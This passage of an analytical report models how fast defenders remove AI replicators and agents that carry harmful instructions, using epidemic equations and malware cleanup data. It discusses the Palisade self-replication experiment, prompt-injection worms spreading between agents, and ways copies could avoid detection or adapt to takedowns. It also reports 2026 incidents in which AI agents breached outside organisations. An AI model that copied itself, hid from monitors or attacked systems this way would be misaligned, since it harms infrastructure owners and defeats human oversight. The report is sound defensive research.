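The main legal objection is that the authorities enter and alter private property whose owners are not suspected of anything. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* notes that the owners in Operation Masquerade did not know beforehand. The Justice Department said it was working with internet providers to inform them. The FBI had legal authority from a court, but the owners had no chance to refuse.

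Remote commands could also break a device or expose private data. The Justice Department said the government had tested the commands extensively on the affected hardware and firmware, and that they neither disrupted normal use nor collected the content of users' communications. The department said that in an earlier operation against the Moobot malware, the FBI temporarily collected routing information, but not content, to detect attempts to interfere with the operation. The FBI also blocked remote management of the routers until owners could secure them, and owners could reverse this change. These assurances are plausible, but they come from the government that ran the operations, and it published no failure rate.

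A court's authority also usually ends at the border. Operation Masquerade covered only the US part of the router network. The four botnets disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026). If the US share was 10%, deleting the malware from every American device would have left 90% of the infections. A botnet that doubles every 90 days would make up that loss in two weeks.

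## The removal term in published models of AI replicators

Researchers have begun to apply epidemic models to AI agents. These systems, usually built on a language model, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A modeller can take a removal rate for a botnet from past cleanups, but there is no comparable record for AI agents, so the published models assume a rate, leave it as an unknown or omit it.

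### Copies of a system and copies of an instruction

An AI replicator sets up running copies of itself without authorisation, for example on hacked computers or with stolen access to a cloud service. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use equations to model the growth of a population of replicators. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario subtitled "Rogue Replication Timeline", describes such a population in words and gives its size at several dates.

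In other models, a harmful instruction or plan passes between agents that people are already running, and no AI system copies itself. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models an instruction that spreads through chat channels shared by agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) covers personal assistants whose users exchange files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) considers an unsafe plan that one agent starts and others continue.

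An unauthorised copy has no legitimate user, so defenders can shut it down or cut off its computing power. An agent that has picked up a harmful instruction usually belongs to someone who wants to keep using it, so the owner cleans it and puts it back into service, where it can pick up the same instruction again, as in the SIS model.

| Model | Host | What removes a host | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
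| Crawley and Tanaka | Active AI system | Spent budget, lost access, detection, shutdown | Unmeasured fraction μ per attempt |
| Ånestrand | Running copy | Shutdown, replacement by a better model | None given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Installed agent | Reset by the owner or by software | 5% per cycle, assumed |
| Wu and colleagues | One agent's working session | Self-correction, quarantine, reset | Unmeasured |
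| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Personal assistant | Nothing | None |

Crawley and Tanaka's model covers some cases of both kinds because they count an existing system as a new member if it joins the population and helps recruit others. A copy of a model's files on another computer does not count until it runs and can add more members itself.

### Cleanup in the AgentWorm model

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents and has more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 84% of trials against agents built on the language model Minimax-M2.5 and in 40% against those built on Kimi-K2.5.

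Their population model assumes that every infected agent meets five others per "interaction cycle". At 84% success, it infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 of them while all the others are vulnerable. The infected population therefore multiplies by 5.2 per cycle, since the original agent is still infected, and the equivalent continuous transmission rate is

β = ln 5.2 = 1.65 per cycle

Cleanup clears 5% of infected agents per cycle, which gives

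γ = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.051 per cycle

R0 is then 1.65/0.051, or about 32. For Kimi-K2.5 it is 21.

The 5% stands in for occasional checks by the agents' owners and is not based on data. Zhang and colleagues did test whether agents recovered without help, and in all 90 trials the instruction was still in the agent's configuration after five restarts. A restart clears Mirai from a camera but does not clear this instruction from an agent, so removal depends on somebody noticing the infection.

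Against Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the instruction on in 55% of trials but carried out the harmful action in only 48%, so in at least 7% of trials it spread the infection without carrying out the harmful action. Owners would have little to notice in these cases, so the infection, like Conficker on a home PC, could last longer than one that causes obvious damage. The 40% success rate also understates transmission, because Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the harmful action took place.

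The paper uses the label R0 for both the 4.2 new infections per cycle, which does not depend on removal, and the 32 infections over an agent's infectious lifetime, which is the R0 of epidemic models. Zhang and colleagues write that any R0 above 1 guarantees a growing outbreak, but this is true only of the lifetime figure. If each agent infected 1.2 others per cycle and owners cleared 60% of infections per cycle, the outbreak would shrink, because each infected agent would become 2.2, of which 40%, or 0.88, would remain.

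The same multiplication gives the share that cleanup must remove to stop the attack. A population that multiplies by 5.2 and then loses a share c to cleanup shrinks if 5.2 × (1 − c) is below 1, so c has to exceed 81%. At Kimi-K2.5's success rate, the threshold is 67%.

| Cleared per cycle | R0, Minimax-M2.5 | Lasting infected share | R0, Kimi-K2.5 | Lasting infected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 97% | 21 | 95% |
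| 25% | 5.7 | 83% | 3.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 58% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 27% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 0% | 0.58 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the rows for 5% and 50% and concluded that cleanup alone can't prevent an outbreak across the whole population. Their equations don't support a claim that general, because a high enough clearance rate ends the outbreak. The result also depends on the assumed five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle, 46% clearance would stop the attack even at 84% success, so the attack would have died out in their 50% case.

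The model measures time only in cycles, so whether 81% is realistic depends on how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasts a day, the assumed 5% corresponds to a removal rate of 0.36 per week (a mean lifetime of 19 days), and the 81% threshold corresponds to 11.5 per week (15 hours). If a cycle lasts a week, the two rates are 0.051 per week (19 weeks) and 1.6 per week (4.2 days). If a cycle lasts an hour, owners would have to clean an infected agent within 36 minutes on average to reach the threshold.

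The outcome also depends on when in the cycle cleanup happens. The equations let cleanup reach agents infected only moments earlier. If owners instead wait until the end of the cycle and clean only the agents that were infected when it began, each of these agents infects 4.2 others first, and the outbreak grows even if owners clean 100% of the original agents. In that case Zhang and colleagues would be right about cleanup, because no cleanup after the first transmissions could keep up.

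The assumption about contacts causes an error in the other direction, because an agent can infect 4.2 new victims in every cycle only if it keeps meeting new agents. If it always shares a channel with the same five agents, it soon runs out of uninfected ones, and slow removal adds far fewer infections than expected from an R0 of 32.

### Recovery by the agent or by someone else

In Wu and colleagues' model, the host is a single working session of an agent. A session can become unsafe without outside influence, for instance when the agent decides to obtain restricted answers instead of solving a problem. The agent may then pass the plan on through messages or shared files. The session counts as recovered when the agent corrects itself or when somebody quarantines or resets the session. A recovered session can become susceptible again.

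As with the Code Red records, a single γ for all these events is enough to calculate R0 but not to predict which hosts will be infected again. A quarantined session can't receive the plan while isolated, but an agent that has corrected itself may read the same shared file again and be reinfected.

With one type of agent, their reproduction number is

R0 = λq/γ

where λ is the rate at which an unsafe session hands material to other sessions and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. Wu and colleagues didn't measure λ or γ. They did test how recipients behave, by giving agents an unfinished harmful task in 20 scenarios and asking them to continue. Depending on the model, agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% when they had an ordinary task.

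With these percentages as q, R0 is below 1 only if an unsafe session makes fewer than 1.05 to 2.5 handoffs before it recovers. At one handoff per hour, removal would have to take less than 1.05 to 2.5 hours on average, which means a rate above 67 to 160 per week. This is only a rough guide, because the tests recorded harmful actions, not whether the recipient passed the plan on. The plans were also synthetic, written by a model with weakened safeguards.

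Wu and colleagues warn against treating the remaining 5% to 60% of scenarios as recoveries and deriving γ from them, because those scenarios include refusals, failed attempts and timeouts. An agent that refuses at once was never infected, so it cannot have recovered, and a timeout does not involve the agent recognising that anything is wrong.

Spontaneous failures can also keep a few sessions unsafe when R0 is below 1, much as Mirai's operators kept their botnet running. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a day and one in 10,000 starts an unsafe plan, which makes 100 new unsafe plans a day. At an R0 of 0.8, each leads to an average of five unsafe sessions, counting the original one, or 500 a day. If the company removed unsafe sessions twice as fast, R0 would be 0.4 and the total would fall to about 167, but faster removal could never bring it below the 100 that start spontaneously.

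### Files that stay infectious after the agent is clean

*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows that a model that counts only infected agents misses the infected files that spread the infection between them. In its simulations, an assistant reads an infected file, stores the harmful instruction in its memory and later writes it into new files that other assistants read. In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps, the infection reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants.

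Each assistant infected early in a run infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. These numbers are not directly comparable with β/γ because the simulations have no removal rate. An infected assistant can keep spreading the instruction until the run ends or no clean assistants remain, so a longer run with more assistants could have produced higher numbers. If assistants spread the infection at a steady rate, removal would have to cut the time available for spreading by 23% to 52% to bring these averages down to 1.

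Resetting an assistant's memory would not achieve that, because the files it has already written stay in circulation. In one run, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections, directly or through the assistants it infected. Some chains of infection stopped for more than 20 steps, then resumed when somebody opened an old file.

A model of this process needs two removal rates. Let an infected assistant write *a* infectious files per week until its owner resets it, at rate γA. Each file infects *b* assistants per week until somebody deletes it, at rate γF. An assistant writes a/γA files on average and each of them infects b/γF assistants, so

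R0 = (a/γA) × (b/γF)

In an invented example, an infected assistant writes one infectious file per week until its owner resets it after two weeks, and each file causes 0.1 infections per week until it is deleted after ten weeks. Each assistant therefore writes two files, each file infects one other assistant, and R0 is 2. Doubling either the reset rate or the deletion rate lowers R0 to 1. However, if every owner reset their assistant on the same day but left 100 infectious files in place, those files would still cause about 100 new infections, which a modeller who had measured only the reset rate would not expect.

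Defenders can also focus removal on the worst spreaders. The most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. If defenders could identify that 20% before those assistants infected anyone, an average of 2.1 transmissions per infected assistant would fall to about 0.65. The paper proposes screening the most widely shared files first, which is more practical because counting a file's readers is easier than predicting an assistant's behaviour.

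### Losses and the critical population

Crawley and Tanaka start with AI systems that act independently. Each one tries to add new systems, and an attempt takes a time τ on average and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ systems for each one that tried. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, so its size N changes as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

In epidemic terms, the transmission rate is κq/τ, the removal rate is μ/τ and R0 is κq/μ. Whatever its size, the population grows only if q is larger than μ/κ.

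Collaboration changes this. All N systems now work on one shared attempt, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls as a power of group size:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ systems. The exponent g is the "collaboration gain", which they write as β. Growth requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ, so the population must be larger than

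N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/g)

The population shrinks below a threshold size and grows above it, even though no individual system has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory finds that 16 systems succeed 10% of the time. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group raises success from 10% to about 12%. With μ/κ at 0.20, a group of 16 would die out, but any group larger than about 463 systems would grow.

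The threshold is extremely sensitive to the removal term:

| Losses relative to additions (μ/κ) | Critical population, gain 0.035 | Critical population, gain 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.18 | 230 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 463 | 86 |
| 0.22 | 950 | 124 |
| 0.30 | 21,000 | 580 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 million | 5,200 |

If defenders removed systems 50% faster than in the example, the critical population would rise from 463 to about 21,000. If they removed them half as fast, the 16 systems already tested would be enough. When μ/κ is near 0.20, a 1% error in μ changes the critical population by about 7%. This sensitivity increases as the collaboration gain weakens, because a small group must then grow much larger to offset slightly higher losses.

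This weakens one of Crawley and Tanaka's proposals. They want laboratories to gradually increase the number of agents they deploy and stay below the estimated critical population. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. With the example's values, 10,000 agents would be above the threshold if μ/κ were 0.27 but below it at 0.29. A laboratory could not set a safe limit without knowing μ far more precisely than anyone does now. Crawley and Tanaka ask for measurements of how quickly defenders terminate unauthorised agents, and present the model as a framework for discussion, not a numerical forecast.

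Growth just above the threshold would be slow. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.20, a population of 1,000 would take about 33 attempt intervals to double at its initial pace, and one of 10,000 would take between eight and nine. If an attempt takes a day, this μ corresponds to a removal rate of 1.4 per week and a mean lifetime of five days. Defenders would then have about a month before the smaller population doubled, and raising μ to 0.23 in that time would make it shrink.

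The equation also describes only the average outcome. All the systems share one attempt, so they succeed or fail together. With κ at 1, a population of 463 has a 20% chance of growing by 80% in an interval and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%. The average change is zero because a few lucky runs offset the rest, but a typical population shrinks by about 6% per interval. A typical population would grow only if it had more than about 7,800 members. If κ and μ were both ten times smaller, the swings would be milder and that threshold would be about 615. The ratio μ/κ alone is therefore not enough to predict what a particular population will do.

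Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction lost doesn't depend on population size, but they note that a larger population may be easier to detect. Even a modest effect could eliminate the threshold. For example, suppose κ is 1 and μ stays at 0.20 up to 463 systems, then rises by 0.02 with every doubling. Success rises by slightly less than 0.02 per doubling, so losses exceed additions above 463 systems as well as below.

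### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Ånestrand instead assumes that a large population is harder to remove. In the scenario, the first self-copying AIs spread in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a capable model. They number about 100,000 in November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Crawley and Tanaka, writing in autumn 2026, describe such a takeoff as not yet observed.

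Governments in the scenario can't eliminate all the copies without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. They target the most destructive copies first, many of which fail to hide and are caught. Copies that earn money attract less attention and make up 70% of the population, compared with 3% for the destructive ones. Even if defenders removed the destructive copies ten times as fast as all the others, the average removal rate would be only 27% higher than if they removed every copy at the slower rate.

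Ånestrand's text gives no removal rate, and the population figures determine only net growth. A tenfold rise between November and April is net growth of about 0.11 per week, or a doubling every six or seven weeks. If the removal rate is 0.01 per week, doubling it would barely slow growth. If it is 1.00 per week, raising it by about 11% would stop growth.

Growth then slows to roughly 0.05 per week, which could reflect faster shutdowns, a shortage of computing power or stricter identity checks on people who rent it. Only shutdowns belong in γ, because the other two reduce the number of new copies. The scenario also includes removal that doesn't help defenders, because a stronger model that leaks in early 2027 quickly replaces most of the existing copies, as one kind of malware can displace another on the same device.

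In one fictional episode about the reliability of takedowns, a cloud provider notices that some customers paying in cryptocurrency appear to be AI copies. Reporting them would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider or one of its employees extracts the model and sells access to it. Real hosting companies have ignored reports of malicious sites when they had little reason to act, and a provider that profits from hosting AI copies would have even less.

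The argument that numbers protect the copies amounts to a limit on removal capacity. If defenders can shut down at most C copies per week, and each copy adds *b* new ones per week, then

dN/dt = bN − C

and the population grows once it exceeds C/b. A critical population therefore appears even if the copies never collaborate. With *b* at 0.11 and a capacity of 10,000 shutdowns per week, it is about 91,000. Defenders could eliminate 50,000 copies, but 100,000 would keep growing. The same 10,000 shutdowns are a removal rate of 0.1 per week for a population of 100,000, with a mean lifetime of ten weeks, and 0.01 per week for a million, with a mean lifetime of nearly two years.

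## Which measured rates could apply to AI replicators

A modeller who wants a measured removal rate for AI replicators has to borrow one from malware, intrusions or malicious websites. The choice largely determines the reproduction number, which for AI replicators is

R = new copies per week × mean lifetime in weeks

If each copy of an AI system made one new copy per week, a copy with the mean lifetime implied by Conficker's median decline would make about 111 others. A copy that lasted as long as an average phishing site would make 0.37, and the population would die out. This 300-fold difference comes entirely from how long the copies last.

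### Palisade's self-copying experiment

Palisade Research tested whether language models can break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%, GPT-5.4 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. The two Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had no access to their own files, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. A copy that refuses makes no new copies, so a population model should count refusals as failures. This lowers the rates to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4, released nine months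 before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs, so newer models would probably do better.

The researchers also let Qwen3.6-27B copy itself along a chain of four machines on three continents, with one instruction at the start and no further intervention. This single successful chain completed its three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three hops.

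The copying time of 54 minutes can't be used as a growth rate because it leaves out the time needed to find suitable servers. At that pace, a copy working without a break would make nearly 190 others per week, but only if somebody kept supplying servers like those in the experiment. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, and every target had a suitable GPU (the type of processor that runs AI models), one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. If a copy needed a week to find each suitable server and succeeded a third of the time, it would make about 0.33 new copies per week. Doubling the copying speed would raise that by less than 1%.

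### How long intruders go undetected

Air and colleagues put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median time companies took to detect an intruder, which was 10 days according to Mandiant's 2024 report, and argue that new copies would appear faster than human responders could find and stop them.

The median has since risen to 14 days for 2025, from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). If we treat 14 days as a half-life, the removal rate is 0.35 per week and the mean is 20 days. The older 10-day median gives a rate of 0.49 per week and a mean of 14 days, so the update raises R by 40%.

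Even so, the comparison with copying time doesn't show that a population would grow. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 16 million within a day, so the population would run out of suitable servers long before the tenth day. A better comparison is between the detection time and the time a copy needs to find and take over its next server. With a mean lifetime of 20 days, the population grows if each copy succeeds more than once in 20 days. A copy would have to find a suitable server at least every 6.7 days at a success rate of 33%, or every 29 hours at 6%. These success rates come from undefended targets, so copies attacking real servers would probably have to search faster.

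After detecting an intruder, responders still have to find every affected machine and shut the intruder out. If this took another week, the mean lifetime would be 27 days and the removal rate 0.26 per week. Cleanup can also fail. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment, routinely survives restarts and standard cleanup.

The 14-day median covers very different kinds of intruders. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, the attackers told the victim about the break-in, as ransomware gangs often do. An AI replicator trying to stay online would have no reason to do that. The median for espionage was 122 days, which corresponds to a rate of 0.040 per week and a mean of 25 weeks. Cases involving BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days, or 0.018 per week.

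These figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated. They leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. But companies probably don't hire outside investigators for intrusions that their own staff stop within minutes, and leaving those out makes detection look slower.

### Cryptomining on hacked machines

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, like AI replicators, need a lot of computing power that the owners don't notice losing. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* cites a 2022 Google report in which 65% of compromised cloud accounts were used for mining.

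No one seems to have measured how long mining lasts on hacked servers. *The Dangerous Combo* (2022) says that intruders can stay in a network "sometimes for weeks", and *STRIKE* (2026) says that mining often goes unnoticed for long periods, but neither statement is a measurement.

In the nearest measured case, attackers changed MikroTik routers to insert cryptocurrency-mining code into the web pages that the routers' users visited. *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, a thesis that followed the attacks for ten months, found that half of the infected routers were patched within 18 days, while 30% of infections lasted more than 50 days. The removal rate was therefore 0.27 per week over the first 18 days and 0.11 per week over the next 32. The average over the 50 days was 0.17 per week, which implies a mean infection lifetime of six weeks.

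The size of the outbreak gives a rough check. Attackers controlled up to 1.4 million routers during the ten months, and about 440,000 at the peak. Even if the number had stayed at its peak throughout, the average router would have been infected for only about 14 weeks of the study.

The visitors' browsers did the mining, so the routers showed little sign of it. The owner of a GPU server might notice an AI model sooner, because the model would take computing power from the owner's work.

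### Stolen cloud keys

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service at the key owner's expense. With a stolen key, an AI replicator could rent machines or run further copies of a commercial model. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for keys that developers had published by mistake, and found 1,748 that still worked. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, which suggests a removal rate of 0.019 per week. The number of exposed keys fell by 10% in the first month, which gives a similar rate of 0.024 per week.

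The 12-month figure is the average age of exposures that had not yet ended, because the researchers started from working keys and traced them back through older copies of the pages. Average age equals mean lifetime if the hazard is constant and new exposures arrive at a steady pace. The ages had a standard deviation of 14 months, close to the mean, as a constant hazard would produce. But if exposures have become more common, the sample contains too many recent ones and the mean lifetime is longer than 12 months.

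Demir and colleagues then emailed the people responsible. Over the next 14 days, the number of working keys fell from 1,175 to 865, a rate of 0.15 per week. By day 172 it had fallen to 660, a rate of only 0.012 per week after the first two weeks. Owners of Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys were quicker and revoked 55% of them within two weeks, a rate of 0.40 per week. Many other owners only deleted the key from the web page, which doesn't stop a thief who has already copied it from using it.

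Keys leaked in public code last even longer, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks. Of the keys and passwords leaked in 2022 that worked at the time, 64% still worked in January 2026. Nearly 70% of the same set had still worked a year earlier, so owners were revoking them at a rate of only about 0.0017 per week, which implies a mean remaining lifetime of 11 years. GitGuardian also cites 2025 data from Verizon, in which the median time to fix a leak on the code-sharing site GitHub was 94 days, which corresponds to a rate of 0.052 per week. That median comes from 141 cases and probably leaves out leaks that nobody ever fixed.

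These keys were exposed, but thieves may never have used most of them. Heavy use shortens a key's life. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) describes an attacker who used a leaked AWS key to start 140 machines overnight, which cost $6,000. If the owner revoked the key the next day, it lasted about a day, which is equivalent to a removal rate of 7 per week. Revoking the key would immediately stop a copy that needs it to reach a commercial model, but machines already rented with the key can keep running until somebody shuts them down.

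### The nearest measured rate for each host

A cloud provider can switch off a rented machine as quickly as a hosting company can disable a phishing site, but it needs a reason. If an AI replicator pays its bills and nobody complains, the online pharmacies that almost nobody tried to take down are a closer match. For a replicator on a home computer, the nearest case is Conficker. A harmful instruction in another agent's configuration resembles a hijacked website, because both remain until the owner finds and deletes the altered files.

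| Host | Nearest measured process | Source | Rate per week | Mean lifetime in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked GPU server | Detection of intruders, all cases | Mandiant | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Hacked GPU server | Detection of espionage | Mandiant | 0.040 | 25 |
| Hacked GPU server | Cleanup of routers used for mining | *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich* | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Rented cloud machine | Takedown of phishing sites | Moore and Clayton | 2.7 | 0.37 |
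| Rented cloud machine | Takedown of online pharmacies | Moore and Clayton | 0.12 | 8 |
| Stolen API key | End of an accidental exposure | Demir and colleagues | 0.019 | 52 |
| Stolen API key | Revocation in the two weeks after a warning | Demir and colleagues | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| Home computer | Cleanup of Conficker | Asghari and colleagues, The Rendon Group | 0.009–0.03 | 32–111 |
| Another agent's configuration | Cleanup of hijacked websites | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 8 |

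At one new copy per week, R equals the mean lifetime in the last column, and only the phishing rate keeps it below 1.

The table omits patching rates because they affect only how many servers an AI replicator can still attack. ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* reports that organisations take about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws once a patch exists, which is a patching rate of 0.088 per week.

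The longest lifetimes in malware data come from hosts that could not run a capable model. The larger Qwen model needs two high-end GPUs and about 119 GB of storage, which rules out routers, TV boxes and the Windows XP computers on which Conficker persisted. The smaller models could run on a powerful gaming PC, but its owner would probably notice games slowing down. Conficker used few resources, so its removal rate is likely to be too low for a model running on a gaming PC.

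A weak device could still host the program that controls an agent and use a stolen key to reach a model elsewhere. That copy stops when it loses either the device or the key, so the two removal rates add. At 0.009 per week for the device and 0.019 for the key, the copy's mean lifetime is 36 weeks. If the key's owner has been warned and the revocation rate is 0.15 per week, the mean falls to about six weeks, even on a neglected device.

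### Why removal could be faster

Running a language model leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning, but they note that transfers and heavy GPU use are routine at companies that work with AI. An AI replicator would therefore be easier to spot on a server whose owner uses the GPUs for something other than AI.

Cloud bills expose large-scale theft within days, although Cloud Security Alliance's *7 cloud security lessons from the aws crypto mining campaign* warns that cost alerts arrive after the damage has begun. But a single copy of one of the smaller Qwen models costs about $170 to $340 per week to run at the rental prices Air and colleagues give, which a large company might overlook. An AI replicator could avoid attention by running only one copy per stolen account, but having to steal an account for every new copy would slow its growth.

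A few large companies also control much of the infrastructure. GitHub works with hundreds of companies that issue keys, including AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI, to protect developers when keys leak. If many copies depend on the same account or commercial model, the company that provides it can remove them all with one decision.

Such correlated removal changes the outcome even if the average lifetime stays the same. Suppose each copy makes one new copy per week and the removal rate is 0.35 per week, so R is 2.9. If defenders remove copies independently, a population that starts with one copy has a 35% chance of dying out. If all the copies share one account, which the provider closes at the same rate, the population is certain to die out, after 2.9 weeks on average. The expected number of copies after ten weeks is about 665 in both cases, but with the shared account this average combines a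 97% chance of no copies with a 3% chance of about 22,000.

When removal works this way, the modeller should treat the account as the host. If the copies together open one new account every four weeks for each account they already have, R per account is 0.25 × 2.9, or 0.71, and the population eventually disappears. An open-weight model running on hacked servers with different owners has no such weak point, because each copy can work without the others.

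AI-assisted defence could speed up detection, though Mandiant's figures do not yet show this. Companies found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43%, but the median detection time rose. If each copy makes one new copy per week, defenders would have to cut a copy's mean lifetime from 20 days to under seven to bring R below 1.

### Why removal could be slower

The gap between the overall median and the median for espionage shows how much concealment can matter. An AI replicator that hid as well as the espionage intruders would have an R of 25 instead of 2.9 at one new copy per week. But Mandiant links the longest intrusions partly to network equipment that security software can't monitor and that is unsuitable for running a large model.

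METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggests that AI agents could also hide by buying hardware or renting it through shell companies. It argues that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert-level security skills. None of the rates in the table applies to such a cluster, because it would have no unwitting owner to notice an intrusion. METR's researchers disagree about how likely agents with only the minimum necessary skills would be to reach a dangerous scale.

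Removal can also slow down because the surviving copies adapt. In the 2018 MikroTik campaign, human operators made the changes. Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign* reports that they began inserting the mining code only into error pages after internet providers and researchers noticed it.

Suppose each copy makes 0.2 new copies per week and the removal rate starts at 0.35 per week, so R is 0.57 and the population is shrinking. If the survivors learn enough from each wave of removals to cut the removal rate by 10%, it falls below 0.2 after six waves and the population begins to grow. Defenders could prevent this by removing the last copy before then, or by improving their methods just as quickly. The survivors would also have to find out why other copies disappeared. It is plausible that copies could share such information, since Crawley and Tanaka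 describe agents in the 2026 incident at OpenAI sharing what they had learned about security flaws on a message board they had created.

### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

The agents in that incident attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began, which would correspond to a removal rate of 0.78 per week if nine days were the mean lifetime. OpenAI could then act against all the agents at once because it was running them itself, whereas agents on hacked servers would have no operator who could do this.

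Anthropic's delay may have been much longer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests went back to April. The earliest tests were 13 to 17 weeks before disclosure, which gives a rate of 0.06 to 0.08 per week on the same conversion. The interval is an upper limit on the detection delay, because Anthropic may have discovered the breaches well before announcing them, and some may have happened after April.

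Neither incident involved a self-sustaining population. The companies had started the agents for tests, and the agents did not need to copy themselves to keep running. The delays are therefore some evidence of how quickly a developer notices that its agents have attacked outsiders, but they are not lifetimes of AI replicators.

Undetected incidents are also missing. If detection were as slow as it is for espionage, at 0.040 per week, about 60% of incidents that began on 11 July would still have been undetected in early October. The known cases would then be mostly those detected quickly.
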